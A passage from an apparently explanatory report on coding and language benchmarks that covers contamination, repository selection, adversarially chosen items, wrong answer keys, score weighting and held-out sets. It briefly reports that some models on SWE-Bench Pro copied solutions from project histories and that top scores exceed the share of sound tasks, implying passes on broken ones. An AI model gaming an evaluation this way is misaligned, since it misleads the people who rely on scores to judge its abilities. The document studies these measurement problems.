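| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

The paper's abstract reports that success rates were "up to 40% lower" on the new benchmarks, which describes the largest drop rather than a typical one. The figure matches GPT-4o's drop from 16.6% to 10.2% on SWA-Bench, a relative decrease of 39% but only 6.4 percentage points. The abstract of the conference version, which Vergopoulos and colleagues published in July 2025, raises this maximum to "up to 60%".

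The number of repositories doesn't explain the drop either. SWEE-Bench has eight times as many repositories as SWA-Bench, yet GPT-4o scored only 1.5 points lower on it than on SWE-bench, a difference that could easily be chance. The 6.4-point drop on SWA-Bench, which consists of applications, is less likely to be chance. If tasks were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 2 to 10 points. The true interval is wider because more than half of SWE-bench's tasks come from two repositories. GPT-4o-mini scored about the same on all three benchmarks.

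Similar scores on SWE-bench and SWEE-Bench don't prove that a few popular libraries represent the rest, because two differences between the benchmarks could have cancelled out. The original fixes in SWEE-Bench changed an average of 170 lines, compared with 41 in SWE-bench, and GPT-4o solved fewer of the tasks with long fixes. But SWEE-Bench's projects are much smaller, averaging 77 files instead of 1,491, which may make it easier to find the right place to edit.

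Vergopoulos and colleagues also compared success on tasks from before and after each model's training cutoff:

| Model | SWA-Bench, before | SWA-Bench, after | SWEE-Bench, before | SWEE-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.4% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11.0% | 9.1% | 13.6% | 9.8% |

They report that GPT-4o's drop on SWA-Bench is statistically significant (p = 2.65%) and interpret it as a sign of contamination. They add that SWEE-Bench's less popular projects are less likely to be in training data, which would explain why GPT-4o did equally well on older and newer tasks there. But the table contains six comparisons. If no model had memorised anything and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 15% chance of at least one p-value this low. The later SWA-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

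Contamination of individual tasks would not explain the whole gap between libraries and applications. GPT-4o still scored 4.4 points lower on SWA-Bench tasks from before its cutoff than on SWE-bench, whose tasks are all from before the cutoff too. But there are only 286 such SWA-Bench tasks, so the remaining gap could be chance.

### Later tests with more repositories

All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to how today's models would do on these benchmarks. Later multi-source tests used stronger models.

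Zhang and colleagues built SWE-bench-Live from 1,319 issues in 93 Python repositories, all created since January 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the OpenHands scaffold solved 19.25% of them, compared with 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified under the same settings. They suspect that models and scaffolds have become overfitted to SWE-bench. (They ran both tests themselves because the scores above 60% on SWE-bench Verified's public leaderboard often came from setups that made many more attempts.)

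The new repositories explain little of this 24-point drop. The model solved only 23.0% of the 216 SWE-bench-Live tasks from the eight repositories that SWE-bench also uses, and 18.9% of the tasks from the other 85 repositories. The 4-point difference has a 95% interval of about −2 to 10 points, so it could be due to chance. Since most of the drop also appears on the eight shared repositories, something else about the tasks must matter more.

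The size of the fixes is one possible explanation. The model solved 48% of tasks whose original fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix changed more than a hundred lines. Developers had also screened SWE-bench Verified for unclear tasks, whereas an automated pipeline selected the tasks in SWE-bench-Live. The repositories don't fully match either, because SWE-bench-Live has no tasks from Django, which supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified.

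SWE-bench-Live has no cap on tasks per repository. Ten of its 93 repositories supply half of its tasks, and all 93 together are equivalent to about 27 repositories contributing equally. That is far more than the roughly four for SWE-bench Verified, but far fewer than SWEE-Bench's minimum of 129.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da, et al., 2025) caps each repository at 100 tasks to limit how much a model can gain from being good at a single project. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, of which 731 tasks from 11 repositories are public. No model solved more than 10% of the tasks in some public repositories, while some models solved over half in others.

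The best model in the original paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6% of the public tasks. By September 2026, the top score on the leaderboard of Scale AI, which made the benchmark, was 61.5%, according to the software vendor Morph (2026). Morph lists margins of error of 3.1 to 3.6 points for the leading models, which is about what 731 independent tasks would give. For a claim about software projects in general, the margin would be about 7 points, assuming 11 equal sources and B = 0.01.

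DeepSWE is at the other extreme, with 113 newly written tasks across 91 repositories and five programming languages (*SWE-at-Scale*, 2026). With the values of B and W used above, and tasks spread roughly evenly across repositories, its standard error would be about 3.8 points. Using more repositories for the same number of tasks would hardly reduce that, but doubling the number of tasks would cut it to 2.8.

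### Projects that drop out

Automation makes it easier to add sources, but it introduces a new selection effect because the benchmark includes only repositories the tool can set up. SetUpAgent worked for only 514 of the 2,377 candidate repositories for SWEE-Bench (21.6%) and 44 of the 154 for SWA-Bench (28.6%). If the projects it failed on are also harder for coding agents, the resulting scores are too high.

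There is some reason to suspect this. Vergopoulos and colleagues examined five failures from SWA-Bench, and three of the projects gave instructions for running their tests only in their own containers, which SetUpAgent couldn't handle. Applications with several connected parts, such as a website and a database, often work this way. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, though, and nobody knows how well agents would have done on the excluded projects.

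The chance of installing a project successfully also depends on its programming language. *EnvBench*, which tests automated setup, reports that the best of three approaches configured 29.5% of repositories in Java and related languages but only 6.7% of those in Python. The two groups had different criteria for success, so the gap is hard to interpret. Still, a pipeline that accepts every project it can install will produce a mix of languages that partly reflects ease of installation. Current agents can probably install more projects than the 2024 models tested, but any success rate well below 100% could introduce the same bias.

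Licence requirements also limit which projects a benchmark samples. Vergopoulos and colleagues kept only projects with permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse. For the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues chose only projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They expected these licences to discourage companies from training on the code. Each choice has a practical justification, but the two benchmarks sample from different sets of projects, and neither set covers all open-source software.

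Evaluators can check for such selection by comparing accepted and rejected projects on features such as size, age and popularity, then adjust the weights to correct for any differences. To detect differences that these features miss, they could set up a random sample of the rejected projects by hand and test models on those too.

### Uneven tests and unclear tasks

Scoring quality can also differ between sources. When Yu and colleagues tried to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded for 9 of the 32 tasks from scikit-learn (28%) but 18 of the 22 from the astronomy library Astropy (82%). If weak tests are more common in Astropy, wrong fixes are more likely to pass there, and giving Astropy more weight would raise the scores of models that write such fixes. The success rate measures test weakness imperfectly, because it also depends on how easily GPT-5 could write new tests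 for each project.

Unclear tasks, by contrast, lower scores. Deng and colleagues had people add detailed requirements to every SWE-Bench Pro task, along with any function names the tests expect. Without these additions, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. SetUpAgent's pipeline has no such step, so some of the failures on SWEE-Bench and SWA-Bench may have been due to unclear tasks.

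SWE-Bench Pro was still unreliable after this human work. OpenAI estimated in 2026 that about 30% of its tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

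Spreading tasks across many sources makes faulty tests harder to find. SWEE-Bench averages only 2.4 tasks per repository, too few to estimate how often any one project's tests are wrong. Reviewers checking all 885 tasks would also have to become familiar with 366 codebases, compared with 12 for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

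## Selecting cases that models get wrong

Adding sources makes a test more representative but not necessarily harder. When the leading models answer nearly every item correctly, benchmark makers often search for items that models still get wrong and build the test from those. This adversarial selection leaves more room for scores to rise, but it makes the scores depend on which models were used to select the items, and it tends to raise the share of faulty items in the test.

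### Three ways to select

Automatic filtering removes the easy items from an existing dataset. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied an algorithm called AFLite. It uses an adversary, the model that decides which items are too easy, and has four steps:

1. Train the adversary briefly on a small sample of the task, then use it to turn every item into a list of numbers.
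2. Train many simple classifiers to predict the right answers from those numbers, each on a different random part of the data.
3. For each item, calculate how often the classifiers that did not train on it get it right.
4. Remove the items with the highest success rates and repeat from step 2, stopping when a round removes only a few items.

HellaSwag used a related method for multiple-choice questions about how an everyday situation continues. Text generators wrote the wrong endings, and adversary models filtered out questions that were too easy.

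Another approach is to have people write questions until a model fails. For Adversarial NLI, online workers wrote sentence pairs for natural language inference, the same task as in SNLI. They saw immediately whether the model had labelled each pair correctly, and had an incentive to write pairs it got wrong. Adversarial NLI repeated this for three rounds, training the model on the pairs from earlier rounds before each new one. Dynabench is a platform for continuing this process as models improve.

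For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote questions and submitted them to leading language models, and the organisers rejected those that the models answered correctly. Several reviewers with graduate-level training commented on the remaining questions, and then organisers and expert reviewers decided which to accept. The exam has 2,500 public questions and a further set that the organisers keep private.

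Early scores on such tests soon go out of date. According to *ReThinker* (2026), most models scored below 10% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and Grok-4 scored about 25%. By 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both scored 47% on its physics questions, and many of their remaining errors turned out to be faults in the exam. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model that could answer most of HellaSwag from the options alone, so that test no longer requires much understanding.

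### Where the gain comes from

Suppose models A and B both always answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly. A gets 60% of the other 200 right and B gets 50%, and on half of those 200, exactly one of the two models is right. Their overall scores are 92% and 90%. The formula for paired comparisons gives a standard error of 1 point for this 2-point gap.

Dropping the 800 easy items widens the gap to 10 points but also raises its standard error to 5 points. The gap is still only about twice its standard error, so the evidence that A is better is no stronger. But the shorter test is cheaper to run, and the makers can spend the savings on more hard items. With 1,000 hard items, the standard error of the 10-point gap falls to 2.2 points, and the evidence becomes much stronger.

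A wider spread of scores does not always mean that a benchmark separates models better. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested how much meaning survives when a model translates a sentence out of English and back. Four strong models scored between 4.33 and 4.51 out of 5 on 100 sentences, and between 3.96 and 4.22 on the 50 sentences with the lowest average scores. The paper describes the wider range as a gain in discrimination of roughly 40%. But halving the number of sentences also raises the standard error by about 41%, if scores vary as much among the hard sentences as across the full set. The hard half therefore probably separates the models about as well as the full set does, with half the testing.

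### Why the selecting model looks worse than it is

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 500 items correctly and a 45% chance on each of another 500, so its true accuracy is 70%. A benchmark maker runs it once and keeps only the items it misses, about 25 from the easier half and 275 from the harder half. The model scores 0% on these roughly 300 items because the maker removed every item it answered correctly.

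If the maker runs the model again, it will get about 95% of the 25 cases and 45% of the 275 right, or 49% overall. The rise from 0% to 49% is regression to the mean. Many of the original misses were partly bad luck, which doesn't carry over to a new run.

The 49% is still 21 points below the model's true accuracy, because most of the kept items are ones it is bad at. Suppose a second model also has a true accuracy of 70%, but its strengths and weaknesses are unrelated to the first model's. For the second model, the 300 items are effectively a random sample of the pool, so it scores about 70%. It would therefore look far better than the first model, although the two are equally accurate on the full pool.

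Repeating the selecting run doesn't fix this. If the maker keeps only the items that the model misses twice, about 152 remain, and the model scores 45% on a further run, while the rival still scores 70%. The second run removes some of the items that the model missed by bad luck, but the test now concentrates even more on the model's real weaknesses.

In practice, other models usually share some of the selecting model's weaknesses, so they also lose points. A model with exactly the same strengths would score 49%. How unfair the benchmark is therefore depends on how similar the models are, which benchmark makers rarely know in advance.

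### What filtering did to rankings

Phang and colleagues used AFLite to filter the test items of four language datasets, with each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, and then gave each filtered test to all 18 models. Stronger adversaries left harder items. On MultiNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary.

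The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. Almost every model fell several places when its own base model had done the filtering, and none rose. Bad luck on a single run can't explain this, because the researchers trained the tested models separately from the adversaries and averaged results over repeated runs. The fall in rank matches the lasting part of the loss in the example above, the drop from 70% to 49%.

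Some of the instability is probably noise. On the hardest versions of MultiNLI and SNLI, all scores lay between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places in the ranking. On the two commonsense datasets, where scores stayed further apart, the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

Questions that people write to fool a model seem to have a similar bias. RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI, scored clearly below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues consider this evidence weak because only two of the models they tested had served as adversaries in such datasets.

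Samuel Bowman, who also worked on that study, and George Dahl raised a broader objection in a 2021 essay, *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* Adversarial selection removes cases that test skills the adversary has already mastered, even if the task depends on those skills. A new model could then lack one of them without losing any points.

### Wrong answer keys

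A model's answer also counts as wrong when the model is right and the answer key is not. Suppose 3% of a dataset's keys are wrong, the model never happens to give the wrong answer in the key, and it gets 90% of the sound items right. Of 1,000 items, it misses 97 of the 970 sound ones and all 30 of the faulty ones. Faulty items make up 3% of the dataset but 24% of the misses. The better the model, the higher this share:

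| Accuracy on sound items | Misses per 1,000 items | Share of misses due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 127 | 24% |
| 95% | 79 | 38% |
| 99% | 40 | 76% |

Requiring several models to fail raises the share of flawed items further, because each extra model has another chance to answer a sound item correctly. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU exam questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these disputes. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

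At least 91% of the disputed questions therefore had wrong keys. The study and an earlier expert review found 114 wrong keys in the whole set, or 2.1% of its questions. The true share is probably higher, because the earlier review didn't cover every question. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which presents that review, estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have errors, but this figure includes unclear questions as well as wrong keys.

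The 91% is much higher than the 24% in the example because the screen was much stricter. A single model can easily get a sound question wrong, but 12 models rarely all choose the same wrong answer. Agreement among models still misses many faulty keys, since the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the 85 keys that the earlier review had corrected.

Disputed answer keys in medical benchmarks are also concentrated among the questions that models miss. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged answer keys without knowing how other models had answered, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, checked every objection. Objections held up for 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 tested models had missed, but for none of 60 questions that all 12 had answered correctly. Because Claude is also an AI model, it may share some of the tested models' mistakes. The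 paper releases the disputed questions for clinicians to review.

Image labels allow a firmer test, because people have checked ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs twice since their original labelling. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used one of these checks to count wrong labels among the photographs that classifiers missed:

| Photographs kept | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All | 11% |
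| Those missed by one older classifier, ResNet-50 | 28% |
| Those missed by all 66 classifiers | 61% |

The strictest screen kept roughly 21% of the mislabelled photographs but under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the photographs it kept were suitable for a hard test, meaning that the label was correct, the photograph had a single labelled object, and no classifier could identify that object.

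Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem despite its expert reviewers. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 98 physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They blamed the model for 8 of these failures, the automatic grader for 4, and the questions or answer keys for 86. Among the exam's chemistry and biology questions, the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The Decoder adds that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. (OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified likewise found many faults among the tasks that its model often failed.)

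GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% on 202 questions to 79% on the 116 that remained after the questions the physicists judged faulty were removed. Removing 86 questions on which a model scores zero would by itself raise a score of 47% to 82%, so the removals can account for the entire rise. The correction is fair if the 86 questions are really faulty. But the physicists looked only at GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, so any question whose wrong answer key matched the model's answer stayed in. This may also have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol over other models. Its score rose by 31 points, compared with 29 for Claude Fable 5 and 24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

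Phang and colleagues found that stronger adversary models kept more items on which human annotators had disagreed about the label. Some of these items may be mislabelled, but others may be ambiguous or difficult. When reasonable people disagree about an item, scoring models against a single answer measures agreement with the majority more than skill. The researchers suggest collecting more human labels for these items and testing how well models predict the split in people's answers.

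### Grammar questions chosen to trick models

Burkert and colleagues at the language-services company RWS built M-GATE's grammar test in a way that shows the effect of selection unusually clearly. A model receives one sentence at a time and must classify it as correct or incorrect. The test has 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, and half of the sentences contain an error.

Three professional linguists for each language wrote sentences that they expected language models to get wrong. A web application immediately showed them how five models judged each sentence: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. Linguists could submit a sentence only if at least two of the five got it wrong, and RWS paid only for those sentences. The other two linguists then checked each sentence without seeing which models had got it wrong, and either could reject it. About 83%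 of the sentences passed this check.

That left 110 to 140 sentences per language. In each half of the test, the makers chose the sentences that the most models had got wrong, adjusting the selection slightly to balance sentence length. They broke ties in favour of sentences that two further models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, had got wrong.

The researchers score models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgments, 0 for chance and −1 if every judgment is wrong. In a balanced test, a coefficient of 0.36 corresponds to about 68% accuracy. The table shows how selection favoured the most deceptive sentences and how the median model did on those in the final test.

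| Panel models tricked | Share of checked sentences selected | Median model's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | – |
| One | 33% | – |
| Two | 62% | 0.19 |
| Three | 81% | 0.00 |
| Four or five | 95% | −0.35 |

The selection rates in the top two rows conflict with the stated rule that a sentence must trick at least two models. Either the makers made exceptions, or the counts behind the rates differ from those at submission. Still, a sentence that tricked four or five models was about ten times as likely to enter the test as one that tricked none.

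On the whole test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did best of the 53 models, each with a coefficient of only 0.36. The median was −0.02, and 29 models scored at or below chance even in their best configuration. Guessing would score about 0, but Qwen3 235B had the lowest score, −0.34, which means it systematically misjudged the sentences. It was not on the panel, so it must share many of the panel's blind spots, perhaps because some of the errors are common in the text that all these models learn from.

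To find out how models handle more ordinary errors, Burkert and colleagues tested five configurations on 541 sentences that had passed the linguists' checks but were not in the test:

| Model | 541 other sentences | Selected test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning effort) | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
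| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 | 0.84 |

Near-chance scores on the selected test don't mean that these models can't detect grammatical errors. But the scores on the 541 comparison sentences probably overstate how well the models would do on all the sentences that passed the checks. The researchers describe the comparison set as free of adversarial selection, yet they included only sentences that at most one of the five panel models got wrong, which selects for easier sentences.

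The gaps between models also depend on the set. GPT-5.5 trails Claude Fable 5 by 0.18 on the selected test but does about equally well on the other sentences. The gap on the selected test may reflect a real difference in how the two models handle rare errors, but that difference may not matter to a company that wants to catch everyday mistakes.

Because the sentences are not parallel, Burkert and colleagues also warn against comparing grammar scores between languages.

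### Choosing the panel

Benchmark makers can reduce the unfairness by selecting cases with models that they won't later rank. M-GATE kept flagship models off its selection panel for this reason, but it ranks some of the panel models and advises readers to treat those models' scores with caution.

Leaving out the panel models isn't always enough, because their relatives may share their weaknesses. Burkert and colleagues checked this by rescoring every model on the sentences that at least two panel models from other developers got wrong. Meta's models gained 0.11 more than the rest of the field, and DeepSeek's and xAI's each gained 0.07 more. xAI's panel model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was not in the ranking, so xAI's gain came entirely from newer Grok models. The differences for Google (0.02) and OpenAI (−0.01) were negligible. The check used only sentences already in the test, so it can't show exactly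 what a different panel would have selected.

Selecting items with a varied panel of models spreads the disadvantage over more developers. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several adversaries, but point out that this would take more resources and that the filter would still favour items on which annotators disagree.

### Checking the survivors

Human checks can address faulty labels. Guo took 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified and tested 36 other classifiers on them. Accuracy was 22% on the full set and 44% on the 444 photographs that both human relabellings agreed showed only the labelled object. Removing photographs with doubtful labels therefore doubled accuracy, but the verified photographs were still hard.

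Published benchmarks also suggest that careful checking works. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear photographs of single objects after models had screened the images. In a sample of 140 photographs that an annotator could judge, 10% had wrong labels (95% interval: 5% to 16%), about the same as in ImageNet itself. AdVQA, a visual question-answering set built from questions that had fooled models, had a smaller share of disputed answers than an ordinary set (10.5% compared with 19.2%), possibly because questions that annotators judged invalid had been removed.

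Checkers should judge each item before they see the models' answers, and they should also check some items that models solved. They need to check the grading too. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives the example of a grader that expects "4" and rejects "4.00".

### Keeping an unselected comparison set

Benchmark makers can set aside a random sample of the candidate items before selecting the ones that models get wrong, then report each model's score on both sets. The first score estimates the model's accuracy on the whole pool, and the second shows how it handles the hardest items. For a model with 70% accuracy, a random sample of 200 items gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. M-GATE's 541 sentences would have worked as such a sample if its makers had drawn them at random from all the sentences that passed the linguists' checks.

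### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

If benchmark makers record each item's chance of entering the test, they can correct the score afterwards by giving each item a weight of one divided by that chance. An item with a 10% chance counts ten times because it represents itself and nine similar items that the makers left out. The method comes from survey statistics, where Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a general version in 1952.

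In the example of the model with 70% accuracy, suppose the maker keeps all 300 items it missed and a random 10% of the 700 it solved:

| Result on the selecting run | Items in the pool | Items kept | Weight | Model's accuracy on a new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 300 | 300 | 1 | 49% |
| Solved | 700 | 70 | 10 | 79% |

The model's unweighted score on the 370 items is 55%. Weighting raises it to 0.3 × 49 + 0.7 × 79, or 70%, which is the model's true accuracy. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because 70 items now determine most of the result. The standard error is about 3.5 points, compared with 2.4 for 370 items drawn at random from the pool.

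The method fails if the maker keeps only the 300 missed items, because no weight can make up for the other 700, which had no chance of inclusion. The model's estimated accuracy might be 49%, and the results would not show how far off that is. Humanity's Last Exam has this problem because its organisers rejected every question that the screening models answered correctly.

M-GATE's selection rates would allow a rough correction. A selected sentence that had tricked none of the panel models would count about 11 times, and one that had tricked four or five would count about once. This assumes that sentences that tricked the same number of models were equally likely to be selected, which is only approximately true because of the tie-breaking rule. The corrected score would still describe only the sentences the linguists submitted. Since they were trying to fool models, the score would be of little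 use for judging the errors in a typical email or report.

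## Reporting scores on held-out distributions

Weighting can correct a score for how benchmark makers chose items from a pool, but not for kinds of cases missing from the pool. To learn how a model handles those cases, an evaluator has to test it on some of them. A held-out distribution is a set of cases from a source, domain, language or period that nobody used to build the benchmark or to tune a model against it.

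### What to hold out

Suppose the accounting firm has 1,000 enquiries from three branch offices. It publishes a random 500 as a benchmark and keeps the other 500 secret. A model that has memorised the public answers will probably do worse on the secret half. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 5 points, so a small gain from memorisation could go unnoticed.

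Equal scores on both halves would not show that the model can handle enquiries from elsewhere. Both halves come from the same offices and contain the same kinds of easy cases and shortcuts, which raise both scores equally. To test transfer, the firm has to hold back enquiries that differ from the rest, such as those from a fourth office, about employment law, in Portuguese, or received after the model's training data ended.

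A drop on such a set is harder to interpret, because leaked answers, poor transfer and harder questions could all cause it. Also keeping a random subset secret helps separate these causes. If a model scores 80% on the public items, 76% on secret items from the same offices and 68% on items from a new office, leaks and tuning account for about 4 points of the drop and the change of office accounts for the other 8.

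A secret test set also becomes less reliable with use. Testing a model over the internet usually sends the questions to its developer's computers. A developer allowed to submit many versions can also tune to the set without seeing its questions, by keeping whichever version scores best.

### Leaving out one source at a time

Leave-one-source-out testing suits programs that learn a task from the benchmark's own data. Suppose the firm wants a program to flag urgent enquiries and has labelled examples from four offices. It trains the program on examples from three offices, tests it on those from the fourth, and repeats this until it has tested on each office once.

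With a random split, the program might score 90%, because enquiries from every office appear in both the training and the test data. Testing on one held-out office at a time might produce scores of 84%, 81%, 86% and 65%, or 79% on average. The 11-point difference is an estimate of how much the program gained from training on each office's own forms and habits. The 65% score also suggests that one office is unlike the others.

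Programs that detect security flaws in code show the same weakness. According to *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024), the study behind DiverseVul, a dataset of such flaws, found that detectors performed poorly on software projects they had not trained on.

The method adds little for a general language model, because an evaluator can't retrain the model without one office's data. Removing that office's questions from the test doesn't change the model or its score on those questions, so the method produces only a list of scores by source.

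The spread of scores in that list still helps predict the score on a new source. Suppose a model averages 80% across ten sources with 50 items each, and the ten scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. Sampling error within each source would alone produce a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. Variances add, so true accuracy has a standard deviation of about √(12² − 5.5²), or 10.7 points, between sources. If an eleventh source is a random draw from the same kinds of source, a score as low as about 52% on 50 of its items would be unsurprising.

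### Vulnerability detectors on a cleaner dataset

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, tested how well detectors trained on an older dataset, BigVul, did on a new one called PrimeVul. Each item is a single function from a real project, and the detector has to decide whether it contains a security flaw. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the detector's warnings that are right, with recall, the share of flaws it finds. With P for precision and R for recall, it is 2PR/(P + R). These are the results for StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters:

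| Training data | Test data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.3% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.1% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1% |

The published accuracy and F1 imply that the detector trained on BigVul found about 12 of the 695 flawed functions in PrimeVul's test set. Its accuracy was still 97.1% because few of the test functions are flawed, and labeling every function safe would have given 97.3%.

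PrimeVul differs from BigVul in several ways at once. BigVul labelled a function as vulnerable if a security fix had changed it, but fixes often change harmless code too, and an earlier check found only 25% of these labels correct. PrimeVul labels a function as vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function, or if the official description of the flaw points to it. Reviewers checked a sample of 50 labels from each rule and judged 86% correct for the first and 92% for the second. PrimeVul also removes duplicates, whereas 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set had exact copies in its training set. It uses the oldest 80% of the data for training and the most recent 10% for testing.

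Retraining on PrimeVul recovered 15 of the 65 lost points, so the old training data explains part of the fall. The published figures also limit how much two other causes could have contributed. Flaws are rarer in PrimeVul, which could have lowered F1 from 68% to no less than about 56%. Removing the exact copies could have lowered recall by at most 7 points, even if the detector had recognised every copy.

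Most of the fall must therefore come from the new labels, the split by date and the removal of subtler overlaps, such as functions from the same fix appearing in both the training and test data. The wrong labels are the most likely main cause, since a detector could score well on BigVul by learning which functions developers tend to change in a security fix. The three scores aren't enough to confirm this. Testing detectors on PrimeVul's labels with a random split would show how much the split by date contributes.

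Later work suggests that PrimeVul is also unfair in places. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) checked some of its functions by hand and found that many lack the surrounding code needed to judge them reliably, so some of the low scores may reflect questions that nobody could answer from the function alone. PrimeVul has still become the usual benchmark for this task, according to *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026). Some researchers now add a second dataset. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) tests a detector on both PrimeVul and JITVUL, which has 879 pairs of flawed and safe functions and includes code that calls each function or is called by it.

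### Public and private code in SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has two hidden sets alongside its 731 public tasks. The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories and mirrors the public set. The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale AI bought from startups. Deng and colleagues published these scores in 2025, with the public runs limited to 50 steps and $2 per task:

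| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

With looser limits, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public set. That is about 34 points higher than its 9.1% on the commercial set, but 25 of those points come from the difference in limits.

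GPT-5's drop has a margin of error of about 5 points if the tasks are independent, and Opus 4.1's drop could be due to chance. If accuracy varies between repositories with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin on GPT-5's drop grows to about 9 points, because the two sets contain only 11 and 18 repositories. All five models scored lower on the commercial set, but they attempted the same tasks, so the same hard codebases could have lowered every score.

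Newer models also lose points on private code, and by different amounts. In September 2026, Morph listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 first on both the public set (61.5%) and the commercial set (51.5%). GPT-5.4 came second on the public set with 59.1% but scored 43.4% on the commercial set. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than GPT-5.4 on the public set, at 51.9%, but higher on the commercial set, at 47.1%. That 3.7-point lead on private code could easily be due to chance. Even so, GPT-5.4's 7-point public lead may not carry over to a company's private code.

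These drops don't measure memorisation, because startups' code may be harder to work with or its tests may be stricter. The held-out set would be a better check because its repositories are the same kind as the public ones. A gap between those two sets would mostly reflect leaks, tuning to the public tasks or chance differences between repositories. However, Deng and colleagues reserve the held-out set for internal checks and don't plan to put its results on the public leaderboards.

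### How a model can pass more tasks than are sound

The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. Looser limits alone raised GPT-5's score from 25.9% to 41.8%, so they probably account for some of this increase. The rest could come from better models, better scaffolds or faults in the benchmark.

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the public set. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. AI agents with access to the code then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). These two counts are the basis for the estimate of about 30% that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared,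 so the true share may be higher.

As on SWE-bench Verified, the top score, 80.3% (587 passes), is higher than the share of sound tasks, which is 73% by the agents' count and 66% by the engineers'. So the model must have passed at least 56 tasks that the agents judged broken, and at least 105 that the engineers judged broken.

Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check only part of the requested feature. The agents judged this to be the main fault in about 30 tasks, and the engineers in 69. Even a model that passed all of these would need at least 26 more passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', on tasks with other faults. In those tasks, the tests require details missing from the instructions, or the instructions are misleading.

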